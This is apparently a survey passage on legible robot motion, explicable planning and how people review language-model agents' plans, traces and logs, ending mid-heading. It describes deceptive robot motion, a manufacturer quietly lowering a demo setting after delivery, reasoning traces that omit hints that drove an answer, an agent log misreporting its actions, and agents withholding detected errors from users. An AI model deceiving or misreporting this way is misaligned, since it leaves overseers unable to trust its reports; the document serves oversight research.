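To plan legible motion, a robot needs a model of how people guess goals. Dragan and Srinivasa assume that people expect efficient movement, so a goal seems likely if the movement so far would be an efficient way to reach it. If the robot has moved from its start S to a point Q, the probability that the observer assigns to goal G is

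P(G | S→Q) = (1/Z) × P(G) × exp(−C(S→Q) − V_G(Q)) / exp(−V_G(S))

C(S→Q) is the cost of the movement so far, and V_G(Q) and V_G(S) are the lowest possible costs of reaching G from Q and from the start, S. P(G) is how likely G seemed beforehand, and Z makes the probabilities add up to 1.

Suppose goals A and B are equally likely, the path cost from the start to each is 10, and the robot is going to A. A direct first move costs 4 and leaves a cost of 6 to reach A or 7 to reach B. An exaggerated first move costs 4.5 and leaves 6 to reach A or 9 to reach B.

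| First move | Term for A | Term for B | Probability of A |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct | exp(−4 − 6 + 10) = 1 | exp(−4 − 7 + 10) ≈ 0.37 | 1 / 1.37 ≈ 0.73 |
| Exaggerated | exp(−4.5 − 6 + 10) ≈ 0.61 | exp(−4.5 − 9 + 10) ≈ 0.03 | 0.61 / 0.64 ≈ 0.95 |

A path with a total cost of 10.5 instead of 10 makes the observer much more confident, but it is less predictable. Dragan and Srinivasa score predictability as exp(−C) for the whole path, so the score falls to exp(−0.5), or about 61%, of what it was.

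A path's legibility score is the average probability of the true goal along the way, with more weight on the early part:

legibility = ∫ P(G* | S→ξ(t)) f(t) dt / ∫ f(t) dt

G* is the true goal, ξ(t) is the robot's position at time t, and f(t) is a weight such as T − t, where T is the length of the trip. In a rough calculation using three moments with weights 3, 2 and 1, a direct path with probabilities of 0.50, 0.73 and 0.95 would score 0.65, and an exaggerated path with probabilities of 0.50, 0.95 and 0.99 would score 0.73. A program starts with the most efficient path and keeps adjusting it to raise the score. These adjustments make the arm swing outwards, without anyone programming that movement.

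### When exaggeration goes too far

In some cases the program would go on exaggerating indefinitely. The cost of the movement so far is the same in the terms for A and B, so it cancels out, and the model never penalizes a detour. Suppose the robot makes a huge swing with a cost of 15, and the remaining cost is 10 to A and 20 to B. The formula gives A a probability above 99.99%, although the trip's total cost is 25 instead of 10. A real observer might conclude that the robot was broken or going somewhere else.

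Dragan and Srinivasa therefore put a cap on the total cost of the path. They tested seven versions of a moving dot's path, from the most efficient one to one with a cap of 320. The 297 participants watched a video and stopped it when they knew which of two goals the dot was heading for. Legibility improved as the cap rose to 40, but not beyond that. In a follow-up, 90 people saw only the first half of the path. They were more confident and more often right with a cap of 40 than with the most efficient path or a cap of 320. With a cap of 320, they were also more inclined to believe the dot was heading for neither goal.

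Exaggeration has other limits. If three goals stand in a row, swinging to either side makes the middle one look less likely, so the direct path to it is already the most legible. The program may also move a robot closer to an obstacle than people expect, because doing so shows which of two goals it is heading for. In a hospital the obstacle could be a patient's bed, so the minimum distance from people has to be a fixed limit that the program cannot trade for a better score.

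### What happened with human observers

Dragan and Srinivasa first tested the difference between legible and predictable motion with 432 people recruited online. Participants watched a dot, a two-armed robot called HERB or a human reach for one of two objects, and guessed which object it was. On a score that combined the speed and correctness of these guesses, viewers of the legible motion averaged 6.75 and viewers of the predictable motion 5.73, while random guessing would have given 2.5. The effect was statistically small.

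People rated the predictable path as a better match for the motion they had imagined when watching the dot and the human, but not when watching HERB. The researchers then asked five new people how they expected HERB to reach, and all five had different ideas. One thought its hand was so big that it would knock over the other object, and another expected it to move one joint at a time. The model assumes that the robot knows what the observer considers efficient, but observers may disagree about what is efficient for an unfamiliar machine.

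Dragan and Srinivasa suggest two remedies. A robot can learn what the observer considers efficient from movements she demonstrates, though this is difficult for an arm with many joints. People can also get used to the robot, which helped in the researchers' preliminary work, but much less when the motion was unnatural.

Dragan, Bauman and colleagues ran a more realistic test in *Effects of Robot Motion on Human-Robot Collaboration*. Eighteen people prepared tea orders with a robot. As the robot reached for a coloured cup, the person had to work out which cup it was reaching for and collect the matching ingredients. The researchers compared legible and predictable motion with "functional" motion, which only has to reach the goal without a collision.

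When two cups were close together, people recognised the right one 33% sooner with legible motion than with predictable motion. Seventeen of the 18 participants were faster, and 12 preferred the legible version. When the cups were far apart, there was no difference, because a direct reach was clear enough.

Little of the time saved carried over to the whole task. Total time was slightly shorter with legible motion, but the difference could have been due to chance. Some participants guessed the cup early and then looked back at the robot to make sure. They might stop checking with more practice, but the experiment was too short to show whether they would.

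Functional motion did much worse on both measures, partly because the researchers had deliberately picked its least legible paths. People also read intentions into its odd movements, and one participant reported being "tricked" by the robot. The planner builds its paths from random samples, with no aim of tricking anyone.

Questionnaire ratings can mislead testers about how predictable a robot's motion is. Participants tended to rate the legible motion as more predictable than the one designed to be predictable, apparently because it was easier to work with. When 16 other people watched videos without having to guess the goal, they chose the predictable motion about 70% of the time as the one they had expected. To find out what people expect, a tester should therefore ask them to draw the path before seeing it, as Dragan and Srinivasa did.

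### Planning to match expectations

Explicable planning applies the same idea to the choice of actions. Zhang and colleagues look for the plan π that minimises

cost(π) + α × distance(π, expected plan)

where α sets how much matching the observer's expectations is worth. Suppose a robot has to deliver a laptop and a cup of coffee. Carrying both on one tray takes 100 seconds, but people worry about spills, so the plan has a distance of 0.6. Separate trips take 160 seconds and have a distance of 0.1. The two totals are equal when α is 120. Below that value the robot carries both together, and above it the robot makes two trips.

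The distance is hard to measure because nobody can observe the expected plan. Zhang and colleagues ask people to watch a plan one action at a time and label each action with the task it seems to serve. If a rover drives to a resource, loads it, drives away and comes straight back, the return trip may get no label. A plan's explicability is the share of its actions that get a label. A program learns from these examples to predict the labels for new plans, so it doesn't need an explicit model of the observer.

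Kulkarni, Vadlamudi and colleagues (2016), in *Explicable Planning as Minimizing Distance from Expected Behavior*, write down a planning model of what people expect. They measure the distance between the robot's plan and the closest expected plan by comparing their actions, how one action enables the next, and their sequences of states. A statistical model learns how these distances relate to people's labels. The planner then searches for plans with better predicted scores, up to a maximum cost.

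A simulated lane change shows why one distance measure is not enough. The car changes lanes in three sideways moves. If it turns on the indicator only afterwards, its plan contains the same actions as the expected plan, so the distance by actions is 0. But if each state consists of the car's position and whether the indicator is on, the plans differ in three of their four states, so the distance by states is 0.75.

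Kulkarni and colleagues gave 20 licensed drivers a questionnaire to build the model of how people expect the car to behave. All 20 said that the car should signal before changing lanes. They disagreed on two other questions, so the researchers left those rules out. The drivers also labelled actions in 40 plans. In a test on 13 new problems, ten people gave the explicable plans higher scores than the lowest-cost plans every time, although seven of the explicable plans cost more.

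They repeated the test with a Fetch robot that delivered drinks and electronic devices. Nine people again gave higher scores to the explicable plans, in which the robot made separate trips with the drinks. Only two people labeled each training plan for this robot. In both tests, people found the actions in the explicable plans easier to understand, but the results don't show that anyone drove or worked more safely beside the machine.

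Padding a plan can also raise its score. A plan scores 0.75 if three of its four actions make sense. Adding four harmless detours that look normal raises the score to seven out of eight, or 0.875, even though the puzzling action is still there. A tight cost limit prevents some of this padding. For actions that could frighten or endanger somebody, designers should set a separate limit instead of relying on the average.

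### Stating intentions in words and signals

Some intentions are hard to show through movement. A robot waiting for a lift looks the same whether it is going to the second floor or the seventh. Veloso's group enabled the CoBots to describe their routes using what she calls a "verbalization space", which Marquart describes as having levels of detail, locality and specificity. The level of detail determines what kind of facts the robot gives, so a developer might hear about battery levels while a visitor hears only how long the trip takes. Locality selects the part of the trip to describe, such as the seventh floor. Specificity sets how fully the robot describes that part, from a single total to every stretch of corridor.

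When a person asks for more information, the robot switches to a more detailed setting. Veloso also wanted people to be able to reply with corrections such as "next time, please come through the other way".

The CoBot descriptions were mainly of completed trips, but a route planner has the whole route before the robot leaves. The same templates could therefore produce announcements such as "I will take the lift to the seventh floor and turn left". A learned policy stores no such route, so a robot that runs one can accurately announce only the moves it has already computed. Language-model narrators like RONAR can word announcements more naturally, but inventing the next turn is more dangerous than inventing a reason for the last one, because somebody may step into the robot's path, so the direction in the announcement should come straight from the controller.

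Timing matters as much as wording. A turn signal that comes on after a lane change is accurate, but it no longer helps the driver behind. *Online Explanation Generation for Planning Tasks in Human-Robot Teaming* (Zakershahrak, Gong and colleagues, 2019) divides explanations into parts and gives each part when the person needs it. The program finds the first action the person would not expect, gives her the facts that explain it, and then looks for the next unexpected action. In the paper's example, a voice assistant suggests instant coffee because the beans have run out. It waits until the user has packed a lunch box to mention that the car is broken and suggest a taxi.

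When an explanation is given in parts, a later fact can make an earlier action look wrong. One version of the program looks for facts that keep all the actions so far understandable. Another explains only the next action, assuming that a busy person will not look back at earlier ones. In a simulated rover task, participants found explanations given in parts less demanding than ones given all at once and strongly preferred them. They suit a person who has to follow the robot's plan, but an operator who has to approve the plan needs the whole explanation before the robot sets off, because it may be too late to refuse when the later parts arrive.

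### Changing the behaviour, explaining it, or both

Legible motion is usually best when a person has to react within seconds and the robot's goal is ambiguous. Dragan and colleagues suggest predictable motion when people work close to the robot but do not need to guess its goal, since surprising movements would make them uncomfortable. They think functional motion may be enough where people and robots have separate, fixed jobs, as on some factory floors.

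When a plan would surprise someone, the designer can either have the robot do what that person expects or change the expectation. Kulkarni and colleagues favour the first option when an explanation would overload somebody in a critical task, or when the robot cannot communicate. But a robot that always does what people expect will never correct a mistaken belief, and it may lose time on every trip as a result. Suppose the coffee cup locks into the tray, so carrying it with a laptop is safe. If separate trips take an extra minute and the robot makes twenty such deliveries a day, it loses twenty minutes daily. Nurses who see the robot every shift need to be told about the lock only once, but visitors may never see it again, so in a busy lobby the robot might still do better to carry the cup separately.

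Explanation is also the better choice when the expected action is unsafe or impossible. The Fetch should not drive with its arm out just because the operator expects it to. It should keep its plan and use model reconciliation to tell her which fact she is missing.

Many situations call for both signalling and explanation. If the robot has to turn around because a lift has failed, it can slow down and signal before it turns, so that nobody walks into it, and then say "Lift B is out of service, so I'm taking the ramp". Sreedharan and colleagues treat the balance between explanation and explicable behaviour as a planning problem. A planner can compare the effort of a detour with that of the explanation that would make it unnecessary, and may find that a short explanation and a small detour together take less effort than a full explanation or a full detour.

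### Motion that misleads

A robot that can calculate how to reveal its goal can also calculate how to hide it. In the example with two goals, suppose the robot is going to A but makes a first move that leaves 9 to A and 6 to B. The observer now assigns B a probability of about 0.95. *Legible Robot Motion Planning* (Dragan, 2015) extended the mathematics of legibility to deception. Sreedharan and colleagues also cover behaviour that is legible to one observer and obscure to another. This could be useful in a security robot but worrying in a product that serves both a company and its customers.

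Motion can also mislead people by accident, as it did in the tea experiment. A buyer can test for misleading motion, whether accidental or deliberate, by filming the robot on trips with known goals, stopping each video halfway, and asking people where the robot is going and how sure they are. The motion is ambiguous if they are unsure, and misleading if they are confidently wrong more often than they are right.

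This test would miss a subtler deception that Kulkarni and colleagues mention, in which a system conforms to or reinforces people's wrong expectations. For example, a manufacturer could set α high during a sales demonstration, so that the robot looks careful and familiar, and lower it after delivery. The buyer should ask for the setting in writing and have the manufacturer report any later change.

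## Reading the plans and reasoning of language-model agents

Users have to judge a language-model agent by text because it has no movements to watch, and there is usually more text than they can read. The agent may propose a plan before it acts, write a reasoning trace while it works, and explain afterwards what it did. Software can also log its actions. These four kinds of text look similar on a screen, but they are evidence of different things.

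### Four records of one task

Suppose a hospital secretary asks an agent to book a surgeon's day trip from London to Amsterdam. The surgeon has to leave in the morning and return the same evening, and the flights can cost at most £300.

| Record | Example | What it is evidence of |
|---|---|---|
| Proposed plan | "Find a morning flight, find an evening return, book both, email the itinerary" | What the model proposed before it saw any prices. The agent may do something else. |
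| Reasoning trace | "The 18:00 is too early if the meeting runs late, so take the 20:15" | Considerations that the model wrote down. Others may have affected the choice. |
| Action log | A booking request with a date, flight number and price, and the airline's reply | Which tools the agent used, with what inputs, and what came back. The log gives no reasons, and the reply may be wrong. |
| Later explanation | "I chose the 20:15 because it was the cheapest" | What the model writes when somebody asks for a reason. The secretary can check the price in the log, but not the "because". |

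People easily mistake an agent's plan for a record of its actions. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) cites research in which experienced developers treated a coding agent's plan as a "faithful proxy" for what it would do.

Users also need to check the log against the result. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) watched people use Magentic-UI, a Microsoft agent that works through a web browser. During one food order, the agent's log listed three items as added to the basket. The participant believed the log, but the browser showed that the agent had added only two.

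### Whether people notice a flawed plan

*Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025) tested whether showing users an agent's plan and letting them correct it works as a safeguard. In the study, 248 people each used an agent for six everyday tasks in a simulated environment. One group could only watch. A second could edit the plan, a third could approve or change each action as the agent carried out the plan, and a fourth could do both.

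The researchers rated each plan from 1 to 5, and participants said whether they trusted it to produce a correct outcome. Their trust matched the plan's quality if they trusted a plan rated 5 or distrusted one rated lower. The second column below gives the rating of the agent's original plan, and the third gives the range across the four groups.

| Task | Plan rating | Trust matched quality | Correct result, watching only | Correct result, editing and approving |
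|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two currency exchanges | 2 | 11–27% | 0% | 13% |
| Credit card payment | 3 | 11–21% | 78% | 75% |
| Television repair | 3 | 3–10% | 44% | 52% |
| Alarms | 5 | 80–97% | 95% | 82% |
| Return flights | 5 | 82–90% | 98% | 90% |
| Trip to Japan | 5 | 75–85% | 6% | 22% |

People's trust matched the plan's quality in about half of all cases, as would be expected if they trusted nearly every plan and half the plans were good. Being able to edit the plan did not improve the match on any task, and made it worse on the alarm task.

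The clearest failure was in the currency task. Its plan put both exchanges into one step, but the agent could perform only one action per step, so it always left one exchange out unless somebody split the step. Only 11% to 20% of the people who could not edit this plan distrusted it, although it never worked. The credit card task had similarly poor figures, but they are weaker evidence of misplaced trust. Its plan was imperfect, yet the agent got the right result 78% of the time when left alone, so people who trusted the plan were usually right about the outcome.

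The trip to Japan had the opposite problem. Its plan deserved a 5, but the agent usually chose an itinerary that did not fit the request from those suggested to it. Nobody could have found this error by reading the plan. Among people who had not edited the plan, approving actions one by one raised the success rate from 6% to 23%, but most participants still let the wrong itinerary through.

Editing also had drawbacks. It raised the average rating of the currency plan from 2.0 to between 2.3 and 2.4, but lowered the ratings of the three perfect plans to between 4.3 and 4.8. Participants deleted steps 394 times and split them only 126 times, although fixing the currency plan required splitting steps. People who edited plans also found the work more mentally demanding and felt less confident about the plans.

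The agent ran on GPT-3.5-turbo, which is now very old, and a newer model would probably make fewer mistakes. Participants earned only five pence extra for each good plan or correct result, and people spending their own money might read more carefully. But the flawed plans were well organised and covered most of what the user had asked for, and newer models are at least as good at writing text like this. One participant admitted to mostly keeping the original plans because "they looked fine".

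### Plans for several agents

A list of steps becomes hard to follow when several agents share a task. *How to Steer Your Multi-Agent System* (He, Kim and colleagues, 2026) presents AMBIPOM, a prototype that draws the plan as a graph. Each box is a subtask for one of four specialised agents, which handle code, mathematics, search and common sense. An arrow means that one subtask needs another's output. The user can run a single subtask and inspect its log before the rest of the plan uses its output.

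AMBIPOM lets a user change a plan in several ways, which differ in how much she has to check afterward. If she edits the graph herself, the software makes exactly that change. If she comments on the whole plan, a language model regenerates all of it, so she has to reread it. If she selects a few boxes and comments only on those, the model rewrites them and leaves the others unchanged.

For this last kind of change, the model receives only the selected boxes and the inputs and outputs linking them to the rest of the plan. This prevents it from changing other boxes, but it can also leave the model without the information it needs to respect a limit on the whole plan. If the secretary selects "find return flight" and asks for a later one, the model may choose a flight that takes the total over the £300 budget, because the outbound fare is in a box it did not receive. She should recheck totals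 and deadlines after every local change.

Thirteen people at an industrial research laboratory tried AMBIPOM and a simpler version of it. They combined direct edits with written comments and had to balance effort, control and the risk of unwanted changes. Most used language models constantly, so less experienced users may find the graph harder to use.

### Finding mistakes in a finished task

Many people will want to leave an agent alone and check its work later. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues ran three studies with 12 people each. In the first, participants ran several tasks at once in Magentic-UI, which shows the agent's plan, a description of every action, and screenshots. One task was to calculate how much a family would save with annual passes to the Seattle Aquarium. Ten of the 12 answers were wrong. In six cases, the agent could not find the youth price and estimated it. Three people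 noticed this, but none of them reached the right answer.

The agent also had to decide whether the family lived in Washington State, which affected the price. On the aquarium's site, where visitors ticked a box to claim residency, the agent consistently assumed that the family lived out of state. On the site of a children's museum, which listed all its prices on one page, it assumed that they were residents. Only two participants noticed the assumption on the aquarium's site. A user could not find either assumption by checking the agent's arithmetic, and a complete list of the agent's actions would not mention a box it left unticked.

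The second study compared three shorter displays: a flowchart of the main steps, a summary with citations linking each statement to a screenshot, and a specification listing the requirements the answer had to meet and the assumptions the agent had made. Participants recognised 39% of wrong answers with the flowchart, 52% with the citations and 65% with the specification. They also took longest with the specification, averaging almost nine minutes per task, compared with about six and a half for the others. The displays came with different tasks, which may explain some of the difference. But the participants' reasons for accepting wrong answers also suggest that the display mattered. They often wrote that the agent's process seemed reasonable, and a flowchart makes it easier to see that the agent visited the right website than to see that it read the wrong line.

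The third study compared the ordinary display with a new one that linked the specification to the full trace. Participants judged 77% of answers correctly with the new display and 73% with the ordinary one, a difference too small to mean much with 12 people. They found errors faster with the new display, taking 230 seconds on average instead of 271. But when they missed an error, they were more confident in their wrong judgment with the new display (4.8 instead of 3.6 on a seven-point scale).

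The checklist's green ticks may have contributed to this. The researchers wrote the checklists by hand from the agent's own trace, so if the trace wrongly recorded a requirement as met, the checklist showed a tick. A real product that generated its checklist from the trace would have the same weakness. A tick should appear only when evidence from outside the trace supports it, such as the price on the aquarium's own page.

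### Explanations and false trust

Participants in these studies could look things up, which makes it hard to isolate the effect of an explanation. *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati, 2026) used problems that its participants mostly could not solve, taken from an entrance exam for Indian engineering colleges. The participants had finished high school, so they could follow the explanations. They were in five groups of 25. Each person saw eight answers from the reasoning model DeepSeek R1, four right and four wrong, and earned money for judging them correctly.

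| Shown with the answer | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Share of accepted answers that were wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60.4% | 54.2% | 47.3% |
| Full reasoning trace | 75.0% | 54.0% | 41.9% |
| Summary of the trace | 66.0% | 51.0% | 43.6% |
| Argument for the answer | 74.0% | 58.0% | 43.9% |
| Arguments for and against | 67.7% | 46.9% | 40.9% |

The last column shows what the paper calls false trust. The table only partly supports the abstract's claim that traces and one-sided arguments made people accept answers whether or not they were right, and that only the two-sided explanation helped them tell right answers from wrong ones. The one-sided argument raised acceptance of both right and wrong answers. But people who saw the full trace accepted more right answers than people who saw nothing, and no more wrong ones. The summaries and the two-sided explanations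 both raised acceptance of right answers and lowered acceptance of wrong ones. False trust was highest in the group that saw no explanation.

The two-sided explanation still has the best results on wrong answers and takes little effort to try, but the evidence for it is thin. Each acceptance rate is based on about 100 judgments, so the gap between 54.2% and 46.9% amounts to about seven answers.

Participants rated the one-sided arguments as helpful for understanding how the AI had reached its answer 83% of the time, compared with 57% for R1's own full traces. But a different model, DeepSeek V3, had written those arguments after seeing R1's answers, so they could not have been an account of how R1 worked. A company that chooses explanations by customer satisfaction may therefore end up with the least faithful ones.

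### Testing whether a trace is faithful

The full trace at least comes from the model that gave the answer, but that doesn't make it faithful. Researchers often test this by planting an influence and checking whether the trace mentions it:

1. Ask the model a multiple-choice question and record its answer.
2. Ask again, adding a hint that favours a different answer, such as a remark that a professor thinks it is C.
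3. Keep the cases in which the model switches to C. The hint is the only change to the question, so it probably caused the switch.
4. Count how many of those traces mention the hint.

If 40 answers switch to C and 10 of the 40 traces mention the professor, the model scores 25%. Some answers would change anyway if the model answered the same question twice, so a careful test also measures how often this happens and corrects for it.

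Chen, Benton and colleagues at Anthropic (2025), in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, ran this test with six kinds of hint. When the models used a hint, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it 25% of the time on average, and DeepSeek R1 39% of the time. Both mentioned hints less often on harder questions. Training Claude further with rewards for correct answers raised its rate at first, but the rate levelled off at 28% on one set of questions and 20% on another. In most cases, then, a reader of the trace would have seen an argument for the answer but no mention of the hint.

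This result applies to influences that a model can use without writing anything down. A model can follow a hint without working anything out, but it may be unable to do a long calculation unless it writes out the steps. In an older test for this kind of dependence, *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Lanham, Chen and colleagues at Anthropic (2023) cut traces short or inserted mistakes and checked whether the answers changed. If an answer stays the same after the reasoning is corrupted, the model was not relying on that reasoning. They found large differences between tasks, so a good result on arithmetic is little reason to believe an agent's account of why it picked a hotel.

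A buyer could adapt the hint test to her own agent by giving it twenty booking requests, repeating them with a note that a colleague always flies with a certain airline, and counting how often the agent switches to that airline without mentioning the note. The test covers only influences that somebody thought to plant. Researchers have to examine the network itself to find out whether it has a plan that it never writes down.

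Training can also make traces less informative. If training penalizes a model for what its trace reveals, the model may learn to omit that information without otherwise changing its behavior. Users often don't see the trace itself. Palod and colleagues note that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic show what seem to be summaries, which can leave out more information.

A problem in an agent's trace is a good reason to investigate, but a trace with no visible problems is only weak evidence that nothing is wrong.

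### Problems that the agent leaves out of its answer

Traces can still contain warnings that users need but never receive. Yang, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Agents' Overreliance on Unreliable Tools*, gave agents built on 14 models access to web search, a second language model that summarised documents, and a program that ran calculations. They secretly replaced correct tool results with plausible false ones and counted how often the agents passed them on.

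| Tool | False results passed on | Same, where the model could answer correctly without the tool |
|---|---|---|
| Web search | 68.0% | 56.4% |
| Second language model | 40.1% | 26.8% |
| Calculations | 35.5% | 33.5% |

For example, all 14 models could name Laika as the first animal to orbit the Earth, but several answered "Albert II" after reading altered search results. Even when the false result was absurd, such as "11" as the name of the German chancellor, the agents passed it on in about one search in eight. Four more advanced models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.8, passed on about half of the plausible false results. These figures do not show how often real tools return false results.

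When agents passed on a false search result or calculation, only 4.2% of their answers included a warning to the user. Most of these warnings came from one model, Muse Glimmer, and without it the rate was 1.5%. The agents' traces often contained signs of the error that the answers left out. Two Qwen models, whose full traces the researchers could read, passed on many false calculations. In 88% and 96% of those cases, respectively, the traces contained a remark that something did not fit, and in 73% and 64% they contained the correct number.

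For two GPT models, the researchers could read only summaries of their reasoning, which mentioned a conflict in 4% and 14% of such cases. The study cannot show whether these models detected fewer conflicts or the summaries left them out. Either way, a user reading the summaries would rarely have learned of a conflict.

A product could search the full trace for such passages and display them next to the answer. Some would probably be false alarms, so the developers should first measure how often traces contain doubts about correct results.

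Instructions to the agent helped a little. In tests on six of the models, telling the agent to verify conflicting results with further tool use cut the share of false calculations it passed on from 40% to 30%, and the share of false search results from 75% to 70%. Accuracy hardly changed when the tools returned correct results. Telling the agent to compare results with its own knowledge worked better for searches, where it passed on 68% of false results, but it also rejected some correct ones, and its accuracy with working search fell from 94% to 91%. A user who needs a reliable figure should open the source herself.

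### Checking the plan with separate software

Another way to catch mistakes is to have the language model propose a plan and a conventional program check it. *Plan-Then-Execute* quotes planning researchers who found language models' ability to produce workable plans on their own "rather limited", but also that the models' drafts could help a conventional planner search. Those researchers tested models that are now old, but a checker is useful even with better ones. A good language model still can't guarantee that its plan will work, whereas a correct checker rejects any plan that fails in its model of the task.

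The checker goes through the plan one action at a time, testing each action's conditions and updating the facts with its effects. At the end it tests whether the plan has reached the goal.

Suppose the agent has looked up flights and plans to book an outbound flight for £140 and a return for £180. The checker starts with a budget of £300. It allows the first booking, which leaves £160. The second requires at least £180, so the checker rejects it and reports to the model that the return flight is £20 over budget. The model then proposes a return for £150, and the new plan passes with £10 left.

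The guarantee covers only what is in the planning model, and this leaves several gaps:

- The goal may be wrong. If a language model translated "back the same evening" as "back on 14 May", a return flight at noon would pass.
- A condition may be missing. The checker will approve a trip for a surgeon whose passport has expired if nobody told it that passports matter.
- The facts may be false. Had the search tool returned an old price, the checker would have added it up correctly and still been wrong about the total.
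- People may not have stated what they want. The checker cannot know that the surgeon refuses to fly from Luton.
- The agent may not carry out the plan correctly.

The last gap can be large. In *Plan-Then-Execute*, the agent had a perfect plan in 717 cases but still got the wrong result in 235 of them. In nearly half of these failures, it chose the right action but got a detail wrong, such as a date. In almost as many, it failed to produce a valid action. A second program can catch many of the wrong details by comparing each tool call with the details the user approved and blocking any call that differs. For the trip to Amsterdam, it would block a booking for the wrong date, 15 May.

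He and colleagues suggest that people could take the checker's place and correct the model's drafts, but participants in their study overlooked most flaws and spoiled some good plans. A second language model could look for missing conditions or unstated wishes, which a conventional checker cannot do, but it offers no guarantee either and may miss the same problems as the first. It makes sense to have ordinary software check dates, sums and permissions, and have people check the goal and the assumptions.

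### Reviewing one agent's plan

The secretary could review the Amsterdam booking using the steps below. Each step addresses a failure described above, but nobody has tested them as a single procedure.

1. Decide how much a mistake would matter. Syed, Ahmed and colleagues (2026), in *Trustworthy Agentic AI*, sort uses of agents into four levels according to the consequences of failure, from easily verified work such as looking up information to irreversible harm. Searching for flights belongs at the bottom. Paying for a ticket is more serious, especially if the airline gives no refunds.

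2. Write down the requirements before reading the plan. For this trip they are the date, the two cities, a morning departure, an evening return and the £300 limit. A well-written plan can make people forget what it leaves out, and a list made beforehand is harder to influence.

3. Match each requirement to a step. Then check that no step contains two actions, because the agent may perform only one of them. "Book both flights" should become two steps. If everything matches, leave the plan alone, since people who edited good plans tended to make them worse.

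4. Ask the agent to list its assumptions and what it could not find. It might have assumed that the surgeon has no luggage and can use any London airport. The list may be incomplete, so she should add any assumption of her own that would change the booking.

5. Have software check the dates, times and total cost. If no such software is available, she can do these few sums herself.

6. For an expensive or irreversible step, ask for the strongest case against the plan as well as the case for it. The model might point out that the last flight leaves only 40 minutes after the meeting ends. She should treat this as a list of things to check, because the model can invent objections as easily as reasons.

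7. Let the agent do the searches without interruption, but require approval for each payment. The approval screen should show the actual flight, date, price and name on the ticket, instead of a sentence about what the agent intends to do. Mitchell and colleagues describe "approval fatigue", in which people who constantly confirm requests stop paying attention to them. Two requests for the whole trip are few enough to read properly.

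8. Check the booking on the airline's website. If the full trace is available, search it for words such as "assume", "estimate" and "conflict". A passage such as "I could not confirm the return time, so I will assume 20:15" tells her which detail to verify before she sends the surgeon his itinerary.

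## Looking for plans inside a neural network

A language-model agent's reasoning trace may leave out its plan, and a robot that runs a learned policy writes no trace, so researchers also look for plans in the network itself. A network may learn to plan without a built-in planner, because training reinforces whatever earns reward, and working out later steps in advance often helps to earn it.

Whether a robot plans its route matters in practice to a hospital that uses it. A robot that has only learned to turn left at the pharmacy may get stuck when builders block the left corridor. A robot that plans may find a way round, but it may also find a way round a barrier that somebody put there on purpose.

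*Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bush, Chung and colleagues, 2025) sets three conditions for saying that a network plans. The network has to form sequences of possible future actions, evaluate them by predicting their consequences, and be influenced by these sequences when it acts.

### Reading a future action, then changing it

When a network processes an input, it computes a large set of intermediate numbers called activations. Unlike the weights, they are different for every input. Suppose an engineer wants to know whether a robot's network already represents its next turn when it is still ten metres from the junction. She could test this in a simulator in three steps:

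1. Train a probe, which is a small formula that predicts the turn from the activations. She runs 2,000 trips, saves the activations at the ten-metre mark, and labels each set with the turn the robot later made. A linear probe multiplies each activation by a learned number and adds up the results, giving one score per turn. If three activations are 2, −1 and 0.5, the numbers (1, 0, 2) for "left" give a score of 3, and (0, −1, 1) for "right" give 1.5, so the probe predicts left.
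2. Compare the probe with controls on new trips. If the robot turns left 70% of the time, a probe that always answers "left" scores 70%. She should also train one probe on the raw camera and laser readings and another on a copy of the network with random weights.
3. Change the activations. On trips where the robot would turn right, she adds the probe's numbers for "left" to the activations and checks whether it turns left. She then repeats this with random numbers of the same overall size, because any large disturbance might change the robot's course.

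The first step proves little by itself. If the robot's input includes the destination, and every parcel for the east wing goes left, a probe with 95% accuracy may have found only a copy of the destination. The controls help rule this out. The network could also compute the turn but never use it, and only the third step tests for that.

Even a successful change doesn't show that the network plans, since a habit can also produce an early signal. The engineer would also need evidence that the network evaluates its options. For example, she could close a door on the left-hand route and see whether the predicted turn changes before the robot reaches the junction.

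### A chess network that looks ahead

Chess is a convenient place to look for plans because researchers can work out what a good plan would contain. In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024) studied Leela Chess Zero, then the strongest chess engine based on a neural network. The full engine searches through possible continuations, as AlphaGo did. The researchers removed the search and kept only the network, which processes a position once and gives a probability for each legal move. Any look-ahead therefore had to happen inside the network.

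The researchers started with 900,000 puzzles and kept the 22,500 that Leela solved but a weaker version of it did not. In one of them, White moves a knight to g6, a black pawn captures it, and White's rook gives checkmate from h4. Leela has a separate set of activations for each of the 64 squares, so if it looks ahead, the activations for h4 should affect its choice of the knight move.

To test this, the researchers used activation patching. They made a small change to each puzzle, such as removing a piece, and ran the network on both versions. They then copied the activations for one square from the changed puzzle into the run on the original. They chose changes that strongly affected Leela's preferred move but hardly affected the weaker network, so that simple features of the position were unlikely to explain the results.

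Copying the layer 10 activations for the third move's square (h4 in the example) reduced the log odds of the correct first move by 1.88 on average, enough to lower a probability of 50% to 13%. For the most influential other square in each puzzle, excluding the changed square and the first move's square, the average reduction was only 0.55, enough to lower 50% to about 37%. A probe could also predict the third move's destination square with 92% accuracy, compared with 15% for probes trained on a network with random weights.

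The researchers also found a component that often carries information from the third move's square back to the first move's square. When they set one number in this component to zero, out of about 1.5 million similar numbers in the network, the log odds of the correct move fell by over 1.5 in more than 10% of the puzzles.

This is strong evidence that Leela looks ahead in some positions, but the puzzles were far from typical. In 83% of them, the opponent replied by moving to the square White had just moved to, usually to capture a sacrificed piece, compared with 47% before selection. The effects were weaker in the remaining puzzles. Jenner and colleagues also did not test whether Leela compares different lines of play.

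*Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (Cruz, 2025) presents evidence that a chess network considers several lines of play and can process information about positions up to seven moves ahead. How far it looks ahead depends heavily on the position.

Leela also may not play the move it finds by looking ahead. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (2025) repeated Jenner's tests on what it calls "forgotten" puzzles, to see whether the look-ahead had failed or been overridden. It concludes that learned priors, which are general preferences for some moves over others, can override the look-ahead. An auditor who finds a plan inside a network therefore still has to check whether the network follows it.

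### Routes through a box-pushing puzzle

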